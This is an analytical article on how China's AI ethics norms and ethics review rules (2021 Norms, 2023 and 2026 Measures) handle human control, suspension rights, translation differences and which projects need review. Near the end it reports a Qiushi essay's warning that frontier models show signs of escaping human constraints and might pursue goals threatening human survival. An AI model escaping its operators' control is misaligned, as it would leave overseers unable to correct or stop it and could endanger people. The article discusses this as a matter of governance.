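# Human control requirements in China's AI ethics norms and ethics review rules

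## The documents and the bodies that issue them

Human control requirements in Chinese AI ethics are provisions meant to ensure that people can supervise, interrupt and stop an AI system. They appear in a code of conduct and in ethics review rules. A government expert committee published the code, the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence (the 2021 Norms), on 25 September 2021. Article 3(4) of the code, the human control clause, calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. The review rules are the trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (the 2023 Measures) and the trial Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (the 2026 AI Measures). Both require committee approval for research and development projects that carry ethical risks. One of the committee's criteria is controllability, which covers whether the system is robust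 and whether its users can control it, guide it and intervene in its operation.

Some projects then face a second check by outside experts. These include automated decision systems with a high degree of autonomy for settings where safety or health is at risk ("highly autonomous decision systems" for short).

### From the 2017 plan to the 2026 AI Measures

The earliest of these documents is an industrial strategy, the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's central government, issued in July 2017. It aimed to make the country a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030 and called for ethical norms. According to the preface of 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), the office in charge of carrying out the plan then set up an expert committee on AI governance, and on 17 June 2019 that committee published eight principles for "responsible" AI. Under the fifth, "safe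 and controllable", AI systems should become steadily more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, until people can audit, supervise, trace and trust them. The principles therefore made controllability a property for engineers to build in, alongside robustness and resistance to interference, but gave nobody a right to turn a system off.

The same committee wrote the 2021 Norms to carry out the plan and set out the principles in more detail. The Chinese text, in the Ministry of Science and Technology's (科技部, MOST) *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), has 25 articles. Six basic requirements apply to everyone who deals with AI, and 18 specific ones apply to those who manage, develop, supply or use it. Article 12, for developers, repeats most of the 2019 wording on controllability and adds that systems should in time become verifiable and predictable. The human control clause was new, and concerns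 what people may do to a system rather than how engineers should build it. In 苏世民书院's *薛澜*, Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, explained the thinking behind the launch, saying that small problems everyone ignores can pile up until society turns against a technology altogether, and that companies and government departments both needed a clear standard.

A second line of documents, about science in general, started in March 2022, when the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council issued the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics (the 2022 opinions). *科技伦理相关政策汇编*, a compilation of policy documents, reproduces them in full. The opinions name life sciences, medicine and AI as priority fields. Organisations in these fields whose research touches ethically sensitive areas must have an internal ethics committee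 to review their projects. The opinions also announced expert review for high-risk projects, in which a panel convened by government checks the committee's opinion. They included a plan to work on legislation for the three fields during the 2021–2025 five-year plan, so that the most important ethical norms could become law.

The earlier texts did not contain a procedure. *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (顾, 尤 and colleagues, 2023), a law firm's client note, observed that the science ethics texts up to then gave broad guidance but little that an organisation could put into practice. The 2023 Measures set out how a project leader applies, how the committee decides and how it conducts follow-up review, in which it periodically re-examines an approved project and may then suspend or end the work. An annex, the review list, names seven kinds of research and development that need expert review. Four come from biology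 and medicine, and three concern algorithms, automated decisions or the merging of people with machines. *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (周, 孙 and 周, 2024), a commentary in a medical ethics journal, counts the list and the expert review among the main innovations. Ten bodies signed the text on 7 September 2023, MOST published it on 8 October, and it has been in force since 1 December of that year.

The 2026 AI Measures apply this procedure to AI. A draft went out for public comment on 7 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review*. The final text is dated 20 March 2026 and took effect that day, though the industry ministry did not announce it until 3 April. 工业和信息化部's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), the ministry's explanation of the text, describes the 2023 Measures as still the common base for every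 field of science, with the new text adapting their scope, application papers, review criteria and simplified procedure to AI. The AI Measures also have their own review list, which keeps the last three entries of the 2023 list, and a chapter on help for companies, such as testing tools, training and support for small firms.

Article 3 of the 2026 AI Measures combines principles from the two lines. *清风物语* (2026), a research institute's bulletin, reprints the Chinese text. Five of the article's seven principles come from the 2022 opinions. The other two, protecting privacy and ensuring that AI is controllable and trustworthy, match headings in the 2021 Norms character for character. However, Article 1, which gives the legal basis of the Measures, does not name the Norms.

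On 30 November 2026 MOST published the newest text, ethical guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots. According to *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (温, 2026), the guidelines call for a mechanism that lets people take over control and pause, adjust or end what the robot is doing.

### Why a practice from medicine came to cover AI

In medicine, a committee reviews a study before it begins to decide whether the risks to participants are acceptable and whether they have properly consented. The researcher can identify the people at risk and ask for their consent. China's current rules for such reviews, in 国家卫生健康委's *关于印发涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法的通知* (2023), cover research on human subjects and on their biological samples, health records or behaviour.

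AI development often has no such participant. For example, a mining company might develop driverless trucks to haul ore through an open-pit mine where people also work, with software deciding when each truck moves, turns and brakes. A surveyor who crosses the haul road hasn't volunteered or signed a consent form, but a bad decision by the software could kill her.

Article 2 of the 2023 Measures covers research on people and laboratory animals, as well as work that involves neither directly but may create ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Review therefore covers the possible effects of a technology as well as the treatment of study participants.

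Chinese authors had been arguing for something like this for some time. In *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究*, 刘, 杨 and 高 (2021) recommended extending oversight of AI in stages as the technology advanced, with science ethics bodies at several levels of government. In *科技伦理治理的基本构成与实践思考*, 操, 王 and 吕 (2023) grouped AI with synthetic biology and human enhancement as technologies whose wide use was causing ethical problems that governments everywhere had to face.

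Loss of human control was not the main official reason, though. In its explanation of the 2026 text, the industry ministry gives algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes as its examples of growing risk. The argument closest to the truck case came with the robot guidelines, from Gong Ke, a member of the body that drafted them. *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (刘, 2026) reports him as saying that engineers can perhaps roll back an algorithm's misjudgement in software, but in a robot the same error may become a physical act that nobody can undo.

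The wording of the 2023 Measures retains traces of the medical origin. They define minimal risk as the ordinary risk of daily life or a risk comparable to that of a health check-up, and their application papers include consent forms and the origin of laboratory animals. The 2026 AI Measures omit the comparison to a check-up, and their application papers describe algorithms, data sources, test methods and intended users instead.

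### Who acts

The mining company has primary responsibility for the truck project, because both sets of Measures assign it to the organisation that does the work, whether a company, university, hospital or research institute. The organisation's ethics committee receives the application, decides on it, and follows the project afterwards. Article 9 of the 2026 text refers back to Article 4 of the 2023 Measures, which requires a committee in organisations working in AI, medicine and the life sciences if their research touches ethically sensitive areas. Other organisations may set one up as needed. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which offers an unofficial English translation of the 2026 text, overstates this duty by applying it to every organisation that develops AI. An organisation without a capable committee can turn to a service centre, an outside body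 under government supervision that reviews projects for others. A service centre may also carry out expert review, but never for a project it reviewed in the first round.

The "local" authorities in the Measures are the departments that each provincial government has put in charge of ethics review, not city or county authorities. These departments supervise the committees in their province and convene expert panels for most organisations there. To find experts, Fujian's science department (福建省科学技术厅) invited applications from specialists in medicine, life sciences, AI and laboratory animals, and from ethicists and lawyers, in its *关于征集福建省科技伦理专家和福建省科技伦理专家咨询委员会候选专家的通知* (2023). Provinces may also write their own detailed rules. Hunan did so in September 2025 for publicly funded research, and projects there now need ethics approval before their funding contracts can be signed. The arrangements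 for AI are still new. In May 2026 the industry ministry started a pilot programme in provinces that host national zones for AI innovation, partly to work out how review should run in practice, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

Two ministries share responsibility at the national level. MOST led the drafting of the 2023 Measures, has the power to interpret them, and runs the national platform on which organisations register their committees and listed projects. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) led the drafting of the 2026 AI Measures and interprets them together with other departments. Under Article 29 of the 2026 AI Measures, MOST coordinates science ethics supervision overall, while MIIT and other departments govern AI ethics. A government reorganisation in March 2023 probably helps explain this division.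 According to 人民日报's *重新组建科学技术部* (2023), the reorganisation moved planning and policy for high-tech industry from MOST to MIIT and left research supervision and research integrity with MOST.

The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, which originated in a 2019 plan, has a less settled role. Under the 2022 opinions, the Ethics Commission guides and coordinates the building of the whole national system, with MOST as its secretariat, and draws up the list of high-risk activities. Under the 2023 Measures, MOST coordinates the system and publishes the list, and it should hear the Ethics Commission's "professional, academic" advice on important matters. On paper, this reduces the Ethics Commission's role from steering to advising. Between the two texts, the leadership created a Party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, at the top of the research system, and the notice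 accompanying the 2023 Measures records that body's consent. The Ethics Commission still matters to anyone working on AI because its AI ethics sub-committee writes guidance, including the robot guidelines.

The expert committee that issued the 2021 Norms is separate from all of these bodies. Article 23 of the Norms makes it responsible for interpreting them and guiding their implementation. The committee does not review projects or grant approvals.

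### How the texts rank

Chinese legislation follows a fixed hierarchy. Laws, passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, rank just below the constitution. Administrative regulations, issued by the State Council, come next, followed by departmental rules, which ministries issue under an order signed by the minister. Normative documents are a large class below these, and ministries and provincial departments usually issue them by notice. Expert guidance ranks lower still, if it belongs in the hierarchy at all.

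| Rank | Who makes it | Texts on AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which both sets of Measures cite as a basis |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | None of the texts described here |
| Departmental rule | Ministries, by signed order | None of the texts described here |
| Normative document | Ministries or provincial departments, usually by notice | 2023 Measures, 2026 AI Measures |
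| Expert guidance | Expert committees | 2019 principles, 2021 Norms, 2026 robot guidelines |

The 2017 plan and the 2022 opinions do not fit neatly into the table. Both are policy documents from the top of the state, and the opinions also come from the top of the Party. They direct what ministries do next, and officials take them very seriously, but neither is a law or an administrative regulation.

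Titles are a poor guide to rank. The Chinese word for "measures" (办法) is used in the titles of both normative documents and departmental rules, such as the 2023 measures on generative AI services. The form of issue is more reliable. The ministry's page for the 2023 Measures, 科技部's *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), shows a notice with a document number and no ministerial order, and the 2026 AI Measures also carry a joint document number. The English terms can be misleading too. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University introduces its translation, CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, as a "regulation", which is at least one rank too high. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls the 2026 text a "guideline", which suggests something softer than a document with mandatory procedures.

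Actual guidelines are offered "for reference". MOST used this phrase in February 2024 when it released two sets of guidelines for research institutions and researchers, one of them on brain–computer interfaces (科技部, *《脑机接口研究伦理指引》和《人—非人动物嵌合体研究伦理指引》发布*, 2024). *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力* (谷, 2026) reports the robot guidelines with the same phrase.

A text can still gain authority when a higher-ranking one draws on it. Article 24 of the 2021 Norms invites government departments, companies and universities to write more specific rules based on the Norms. One example is 重庆市科学技术局's *关于印发《重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引》的通知* (2024), an ethics review guide that Chongqing's science bureau labels an administrative normative document. It lists the 2021 Norms among its bases, alongside the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress.

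## What the 2021 human control clause asks for

The human control clause is the fourth of six basic requirements in the 2021 Norms. It is a single sentence under the heading "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信). Under the clause, humans should have full power to make their own decisions. They have the right to choose whether to accept an AI service and the right, at any time, to withdraw from an interaction with AI or suspend an AI system's operation. The clause also states that AI should always remain under human control.

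In the Chinese text, only commas separate the five parts, so the role of the last one is unclear. It could be the result that the first four should bring about, or a further demand. The difference matters for software that nobody talks to or refuses, such as a program that balances loads on a power grid. If the last part is a result, an operator who can switch the program off has probably done enough. If it is a further demand, someone must also watch the program while it runs, because an off switch gives no control if nobody thinks to use it. The word "always" (始终) favours the second reading. So does the translation in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), which gives the last part its own sentence.

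### The Chinese wording and two translations

AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, includes a second English version, *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which is an unofficial third-party translation. AGORA lists the Norms as proposed and not yet enacted, which is misleading because Article 25 put them into effect on the day of publication. The two English versions agree on most of the clause but differ on three points.

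| Chinese | Literal meaning | CSET | AGORA version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 充分自主决策权 | full power to decide for oneself | "fully autonomous decision-making rights" | "full power for decision-making" |
| 选择是否接受 | choose whether to accept | "accept or reject" | "choose whether to accept" |
| 随时退出 | withdraw at any time | "withdraw" | "withdraw" |
| 随时中止 | suspend at any time | "terminate" | "suspend" |
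| 始终处于人类控制之下 | always under human control | "always under human control" | "always under meaningful human control" |

CSET's "terminate" is too strong. In legal Chinese, 中止 normally means a break after which the activity may resume, as when a court suspends a case. The word for a final end is 终止, which differs by one character and sounds the same. 中止 can also mean giving something up partway (criminal law uses it for an offender who abandons a crime), so "discontinue" is also defensible. *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time*, Shen's news report from the week after the norms were published, uses that word.

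The choice between "terminate" and "suspend" affects how the mining company designs its system. A right to terminate requires a way to shut the trucks down permanently. A right to suspend takes more engineering, because a truck has to stop somewhere safe, hold its brakes under load, and restart only after someone has checked the road. The robot guidelines of November 2026 avoid the problem by listing pausing and ending separately. In practice, though, the two rights differ less than the words suggest, because the clause doesn't limit how long a suspension may last or settle who may lift it. A mine manager who suspends the fleet and never restarts it has effectively terminated it.

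The AGORA version errs in the other direction by adding "meaningful" before "human control", where the Chinese has no adjective. "Meaningful human control" is a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it usually means that the person in charge understands what the system is doing and has the time and means to change the outcome. A loan officer who approves every score from a bank's credit model because there is no time to open the files has control only on paper. If the clause contained "meaningful", a reviewer could cite that word to find a breach. Without it, the reviewer has to rely on "full" (充分) in the first part and argue that someone who lacks the time to disagree does not have full power to decide. That seems a fair argument, but the bank could answer that the officer was always free to reject a score, and the Chinese wording gives that answer some support.

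The translators also differ on the first part. The character 权 can stand for a right (权利) or a power (权力), and CSET translates it as "right" while AGORA's translator uses "power". A right is a claim against somebody, such as a supplier, whereas a power is authority to settle a matter, which bears on how an organisation divides decisions between staff and software. "Power" probably fits decision-making better, although the next three parts use 有权, the ordinary Chinese for being entitled to do something. CSET's "fully autonomous" refers to the autonomy of people, which readers who know the phrase as a description of machines may misread.

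### Who holds the rights

The clause gives all its rights to 人类, "humans" or "humankind". Other articles use narrower terms, such as "user" (用户) in Articles 16 and 17 and "natural person" (自然人) in Article 2. Taken literally, the clause gives the right to suspend an AI system to humankind as a whole, which cannot exercise it collectively. The next requirement, Article 3(5), uses the same collective noun to make humans ultimately responsible. Readers have to look to the specific requirements in the later chapters to find out which person may do what.

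The Norms are clearest about customers. Under Article 16, suppliers must tell users that a product contains AI, make its functions and limits clear, and offer a simple, easily understood way to choose or leave the AI mode. This gives customers a practical way to use their rights of refusal and withdrawal, but it does not let them suspend the system itself. It also works only if the service has a mode without AI, which the Norms do not require for everyone. Article 3(2) calls for alternatives "as needed" for customers in vulnerable or special groups. Other customers who refuse the AI may have to go without the service.

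The right to suspend an AI system most naturally belongs to its operators. "Use" in the Norms covers buying and operating AI as well as consuming it, so a bank that licenses a credit model and a technician who supervises driverless trucks are both users. Under Article 22, users should acquire the skills they need for operation, maintenance and emergencies. This is the only article that deals with knowing how to stop a machine, and the right to stop one is of little use without that knowledge. The article makes users responsible for learning, however, and does not call for suppliers to train them.

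Under Article 17, suppliers should monitor their systems, respond to user feedback, guard against systemic failures, and prepare plans for emergencies and for compensating losses. They should also be ready at any time to help "relevant parties" (相关主体) intervene in the system in accordance with laws and regulations. The human control clause lets people suspend a system at any time without conditions, but Article 17 calls for suppliers to help only if the intervention is lawful.

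That condition makes most sense if the drafters counted public authorities among the relevant parties. Elsewhere, the Norms mainly assign duties to the state. Articles 5 to 9 apply to those who plan, regulate and supervise AI, and Article 7 forbids them to use their power improperly against the rights of people and organisations. An official who wanted to halt the mine's trucks would need a legal power from another text, because the Norms add only that the supplier ought to cooperate.

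The norms give bystanders the least control. Under Article 19, users of AI should respect the right of relevant parties not to use it and avoid causing unintended harm to the lawful rights of others. Under Article 15, suppliers should prevent injuries caused by faulty design. These provisions protect a surveyor on the haul road but give her no say over the trucks. A right not to use them doesn't help her, because she isn't using them. If she has a right to stop one, it can only come from the word "humans" in the human control clause.

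### A chatbot, a credit model and a fleet of trucks

A chatbot for the general public fits the clause best. A user can decline to open it, close the conversation, or interrupt an answer halfway. Even here, the right to suspend "the AI system" can reasonably cover only the user's own session, since suspending the whole service would take it away from everyone else. The decision to halt the entire service has to stay with the company or an authority.

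If a phone company replaces its help desk with a chatbot and puts the route to a human agent several menus deep, it falls short of Article 16, because customers can hang up but have no simple way out of the AI mode. If a chatbot also acts for its user, say by booking flights, closing the window ends the interaction but may leave the booking running. Users then need separate ways to withdraw from the interaction and to suspend the system's operation, and a design with only the first would not satisfy the clause.

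When a bank uses an AI credit model, the loan applicant most needs the rights but never interacts with the model. She sees only the refusal letter. Article 16 helps her only if she counts as a user. She arguably does, as a customer of the bank's lending service, and the bank should then tell her that AI is involved and offer her a way to opt out. If only the bank's staff are users, she has to rely on Article 19 and the right not to use AI, and the bank could reply that she was never using it. The first reading is better because Article 16 refers to products and services that use AI, and a loan decision is such a service.

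The bank decides whether to suspend the model, but suspension can harm others. Suppose the bank switches the model off after finding that it marks down applicants from one district. Those applicants benefit, but a shop owner elsewhere who needs a loan by Friday to pay wages may now wait weeks for a human decision. The past year's refusals also remain in force until somebody reopens them. Control of a credit model therefore probably depends less on being able to switch it off than on having staff who can examine a score, overrule it and correct earlier decisions. The first part of the clause, on the power to decide, covers this better than the part on suspension.

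Stopping the mine trucks to protect one person can endanger others. If the surveyor sees a loaded truck coming towards her and presses an emergency stop that controls only that truck, it halts on a ramp, and the driver of a water tanker close behind may run into it. If the control halts the whole fleet, the other trucks stop wherever they are, perhaps across a road that an ambulance needs or near an edge with a load half tipped. All these people have the same rights under the clause, which gives no order of priority. A worker could also stop the fleet by mistake or out of malice.

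Other parts of the Norms offer some help. Article 3(1) puts the public interest first, and Article 19's warning against unintended harm applies equally to the person who presses the stop button and the company that bought the trucks. Together they support a graded arrangement. Anyone on site could stop a truck that endangers them, the software would slow the vehicles behind it, and only the control room could suspend or restart the fleet. This limits the surveyor's right to suspend a system "at any time", but it probably protects more people than unrestricted stop buttons would. The Norms neither require this arrangement nor rule it out, so another company could let only the control room stop trucks and argue that humans were still in control.

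The right to refuse barely applies in the mine. The trucks serve the company, which has accepted the service, and the surveyor can avoid them only by staying off the road where she works. The clause seems intended for consumers, since it refers to accepting "services". Whether an employee may decline to work near an autonomous machine is a question of labour and safety law.

### Missing details

The human control clause does not name who is responsible for meeting it. Article 3 requires "all kinds of AI activities" to follow the six requirements, and the sentence on human control has no grammatical subject. If a truck has no emergency stop, the developer can say the buyer did not order one, the supplier can say it sold what the developer built, and the mine can say it bought a finished product. Later articles divide some of the responsibilities, but none assigns the duty to install a way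 to stop the system. The closest is Article 17, which concerns helping others to intervene.

The norms also set no technical standard for controllability. Article 12 calls on developers to improve it in design, implementation and use, but gives no test for when a system is controllable enough. Article 12 is also hard to reconcile with the human control clause, because it says systems should "gradually" (逐步) become open to supervision and predictable, while the clause calls for humans to be in control "always". A developer whose trucks still behave unpredictably in fog could claim progress under Article 12, but nobody could honestly describe those trucks as always under control. The ethics review rules later addressed part of this problem by requiring committees to assess controllability.

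The clause also sets no limit on how long a system may take to respond. "At any time" covers only when a person may act. A three-second delay makes no difference to a bank suspending its credit model, but a truck travelling at 36 kilometres an hour would go another thirty metres before it began to brake. The Norms do not mention systems that were already running in September 2021, and set no date by which their owners should add a way to suspend them.

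Some of this vagueness was deliberate. The committee presented the Norms as ethical guidance covering everything from government planning to a consumer's purchase, and a response time that suits a truck would make no sense for a translation app. It left the details to the more specific rules it invited in Article 24. Until those rules are written, compliance is harder to judge, particularly as the Norms also contain no penalties, a point CSET made in its 2021 introductory note.

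### Reception in 2021

The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, treated the clause partly as consumer protection. Shen wrote there that the Norms emphasised user rights and suited Beijing's campaign to rein in its big technology companies. The text supports this reading well. Article 14 forbids companies from disrupting competition through data or platform monopolies, and the right to leave an AI service matters most to people dealing with a dominant platform.

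Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the German think tank Mercator Institute for China Studies, told Shen that the Norms were the Chinese government's first specification on AI ethics, and that earlier documents held only high-level principles. She thought China was choosing a "heavy-handed model", in which the state tries to manage long-term social changes "from social alienation to existential risks". She called the thinking behind it remarkably forward-looking.

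"Heavy-handed" seems the weaker part of this judgement, at least for the human control clause, which created no regulator, licence or inspection. Her remark about existential risk has held up better. The Norms don't describe an AI that escapes its operators, and the rights of refusal and withdrawal make sense without that danger. But the last part of the clause is broad enough to cover it, and Chinese officials have since used the clause that way.

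### How later statements use the phrase

The last part of the clause has stayed in use longer than the rest. In November 2022 the Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) urged governments to require research and development bodies to keep AI always under human control, and warned against the premature use of technologies that may have serious consequences. The paper's nearest provision to a right of withdrawal asks governments to improve the ways people can revoke permission to use their personal information. It does not mention a right to refuse an AI service or to stop a system.

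The Global AI Governance Initiative, *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), exactly repeats the sixteen-character phrase from the 2021 Norms. The grammatical subject is again the research and development body (研发主体), which should also make AI more explainable and predictable and improve data quality. China submitted the Initiative to a United Nations panel on science and technology in November 2025 as *Contribution by China* (2025).

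The two diplomatic texts thus assign the duty to developers, whereas the clause did not assign it to anyone. This choice has a practical basis, since nobody can suspend a truck's operation if its designers provided no way to do so. But the texts omit the rights in the clause. A developer can satisfy the Initiative by keeping a system under its own control, even if customers, operators and bystanders have no way to stop it.

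In China, a cybersecurity standards committee stayed closer to the original idea. Its *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* of May 2026 call for mechanisms for human control, emergency response and intervention at key stages, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). They also call on organisations to keep human judgement, supervision, intervention and correction in key processes, so that AI does not replace too much human decision-making. This is close to what the loan officer needs. Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the guidelines, so some of China's largest AI developers at least know what is expected. However, the committee describes the document as a principle-based reference, and like the 2021 Norms, it does not specify how to build these controls.

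In July 2026, President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), whose Chinese text contains the same sixteen-character phrase. He called on countries to build systems of law, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and said AI should be a trusted tool. Near the end he added that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures against loss of control (防范失控). The 2021 Norms do not mention loss of control, and its inclusion here gives the old phrase a stronger meaning. Xi addressed states, as expected at a diplomatic meeting, and did not discuss what an individual may refuse or suspend.

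The conference's closing document, a non-binding chair's statement, followed him closely (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2026). Point 7 calls on countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Point 9 is more useful to someone who has to check a system, because it calls for AI agents to have clearly defined decision-making authority, limits on their behaviour, and ways to trace their actions and raise an alert when there is a risk. An engineer could turn that into a list of actions a truck may take without human approval.

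An action plan on international AI ethics governance, released on the day of Xi's speech under the guidance of MIIT and other bodies, may not contain the phrase. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) lists the plan's subjects, including ethics across the whole life cycle of AI, tiered control of risks and cooperation along the industrial chain. The plan promotes technologies for explainability, privacy protection and correcting bias. Neither that article nor Xinhua's Chinese report mentions human control. News summaries leave things out, so this is weak evidence about the plan's contents, but it suggests that human control was not what the ministry most wanted to publicize.

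The bluntest statement came in November 2026 from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. 青原's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. The control phrase appears in the essay's section on remedies, in a passage that repeats Xi's July wording almost unchanged. A shorter *Qiushi* piece of 27 November repeats the warning but not the control phrase.

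In 2021 the committee put human control at the end of a list of things that people may refuse, leave or stop. The *Qiushi* essay instead describes human control as a defence against a danger to the human species, and gives governments the job of providing it. It says governments should set red lines for safety, build monitoring and emergency systems, and leave industry reasonable room to experiment, with each country free to choose its own model of regulation. The essay does not explain how anyone would regain control of a model once they had lost it.

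## Deciding whether a project needs review and counts as highly autonomous

The human control clause applies to every AI activity, but the ethics review rules cover only some projects. An organisation has to decide, in order, whether the work counts as research or development, whether it may create one of the ethical risks named in the Measures, and whether it is on the review list. Work that meets the first two conditions needs approval from an ethics committee, and work on the list also needs expert review.

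### Research, development and the named risks

Article 2 of the 2026 AI Measures, as reprinted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics (中国科学院物理研究所), covers AI research, technology development "and other activities" (等活动) in mainland China. A mining company that trains driving software on its own haul roads is clearly developing technology. One that buys finished trucks and uses them as delivered probably isn't, and the duty to seek review then falls on the manufacturer. Many buyers fall between these cases because they supply maps, set speed limits and have the software retrained after a near miss. A committee could treat this work as development, and probably should, because it changes how the trucks behave around people.

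Local rules can require review in more cases than the national rules do. Chongqing's review guide adds a category for managing, developing, supplying and using AI, so a mine there may need committee approval even for trucks it bought ready-made. Using those trucks would not by itself require expert review, because all three AI entries on the national list cover only research and development.

The 2026 text keeps the risks named in the 2023 Measures, from life and health to sustainable development, and adds human dignity. This addition makes it easier to require review of projects such as software that scores job applicants by their facial expressions, which injures nobody and is hard to describe as a threat to public order. Dignity is also the easiest ground for reviewing a bank's credit model, because discrimination is not a named risk, although the committee later has to check for it. The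 threshold is low because the activity only has to be one that "may" (可能) bring such risks, and neither set of Measures specifies how likely or serious they must be.

It is unclear whether projects that use personal data but carry no obvious risk need review. An example is a model that predicts which customers will renew a magazine subscription. In CSET's translation, Article 2(1) of the 2023 Measures covers scientific activities that use "personal information or data", whatever their risk. The 2026 AI Measures have no such category. The 2026 text could be read as replacing the 2023 Measures for AI because it is newer and more specific, in which case the subscription model would not need review. It could also be read as leaving the model under the 2023 Measures, because Article 35 of the 2026 text says they apply to anything it does not cover. The second reading fits better with the industry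 ministry's description of the 2023 Measures as the common base. Under that reading, almost every model trained on customer records would need review, but the burden would be modest because projects with no more than everyday risk qualify for a simplified procedure.

The people proposing a project are the first to decide whether it needs review. Under Article 9 of the 2023 Measures, they assess its risks using methods set by the committee, and the project leader applies for review if the work is in scope. The committee then determines whether the project is on the review list. A leader who wrongly concludes that a project is out of scope may therefore never submit it to the committee.

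### The three AI entries on the list

The three-entry list attached to the 2026 AI Measures, which MIIT and MOST can jointly change, does not replace the longer 2023 list. Clinical studies of invasive brain–computer interfaces, for example, appear only on the 2023 list, so a team that uses AI to decode signals from implanted electrodes has to check both lists.

One entry covers human–machine fusion systems (人机融合系统) that strongly influence people's behaviour, emotions, or life and health. Neither text defines fusion. The clearest example is a brain–computer interface, which MOST's 2024 guidelines describe as a direct information channel between the brain and an external device, in which a machine-learning model decodes what a person intends and turns it into commands. Companion chatbots are a less clear case. A chatbot may well influence a lonely user's emotions more strongly than a headset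 does, but it isn't physically connected to the user. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's article, treats ethics review as the underlying safeguard for human-like AI in general, from chat to robots. That supports reading the entry broadly as a matter of policy, but "fusion" suggests a closer connection than conversation, so a committee could reasonably decide that the entry doesn't cover an ordinary companion app.

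Another entry covers algorithms, applications and systems able to mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness. The Chinese wording in the industry ministry's explanation joins the two abilities with 和, "and", whereas CSET's translation of the same entry in the 2023 list has "or". If a system needs both, a tool that gathers petition signatures might fall outside the entry, because it could mobilise people without shaping what they believe. Committees are unlikely to make this distinction. Internet regulation already uses a similar phrase. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that recommendation services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" must file their algorithms with the authorities and undergo a security assessment. An organisation that has filed on this basis would find it hard to argue to its ethics committee that the system has no such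 influence.

The remaining entry, on highly autonomous decision systems, reads in Chinese 面向存在安全、人身健康风险等场景的具有高度自主能力的自动化决策系统的研发. It has four parts, and a project must meet all of them.

- **Research and development (研发).** Running a finished system does not count. Building a new version does.
- **An automated decision system (自动化决策系统).** China's Personal Information Protection Law uses "automated decision-making" for programs that assess people's habits, interests, health, finances or credit and then decide something. On that definition the mine trucks would not qualify, because they assess roads and obstacles. But the list does not borrow the definition, and an entry about physical danger would lose most of its purpose if it left out machines that move.
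- **A high degree of autonomous capability (高度自主能力).** The last two characters mean "capability", which both English translations leave out. The word directs attention to what the system can do, whatever its operator currently allows.
- **A scenario with safety or health risks.** The system must be "aimed at" (面向) such a scenario. The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, so a threat to the power supply can count even if nobody is hurt. The character 等, "and the like", leaves room for similar risks.

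CSET's introductory note to the 2023 Measures summarises this entry as covering systems that could endanger human life, but the entry also covers risks of non-fatal injury, such as broken bones.

### What "high" might mean

No official text sets a threshold for a high degree of autonomy. The public could have asked for one in two consultations. AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), released that April, has the entry on highly autonomous systems in the same words as the final version in CSET's English translation. The entry is also unchanged in the Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), the consultation draft of the AI Measures. The ministry's explanation of April 2026 repeats it without comment.

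The text around the entry did change in 2023. The draft introduced a list of "high-risk" activities, while the final Article 25 refers to activities "requiring expert reconsideration". A company can therefore no longer argue that its project is too safe for a high-risk list, but it can still point out that Article 25 is meant for "emerging" activities that may create "significant" ethical risks. This is probably the best reason a lift does not need expert reconsideration, even though it automatically decides when to move people.

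The most developed scale is for driving automation, running from Level 0, where the driver does everything apart from some emergency assistance, to Level 5, where the vehicle can drive itself anywhere. At Level 2, the system steers and brakes while the driver keeps watch. At Level 3, it drives under set conditions, but the driver may have to take over. At Level 4, it drives under set conditions without help. Chinese officials call Level 4 "highly automated driving" (高度自动驾驶). A 2022 draft from the Ministry of Transport (交通运输部), *自动驾驶汽车运输安全服务指南（试行）*, places highly automated vehicles between conditionally and fully automated ones. Shanghai's 2023 plan for testing cars without a safety driver, *上海市无驾驶（安全）员智能网联汽车测试技术方案*, applies to vehicles with highly automated functions.

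If "high" on the review list means what it does in the driving texts, the threshold is Level 4. The analogy is useful but inexact, because the driving texts use 自动 ("automatic"), while the list uses 自主 ("autonomous" or "self-directed"). The driving texts also cover road vehicles and don't define a Level 4 for systems in hospitals or power stations.

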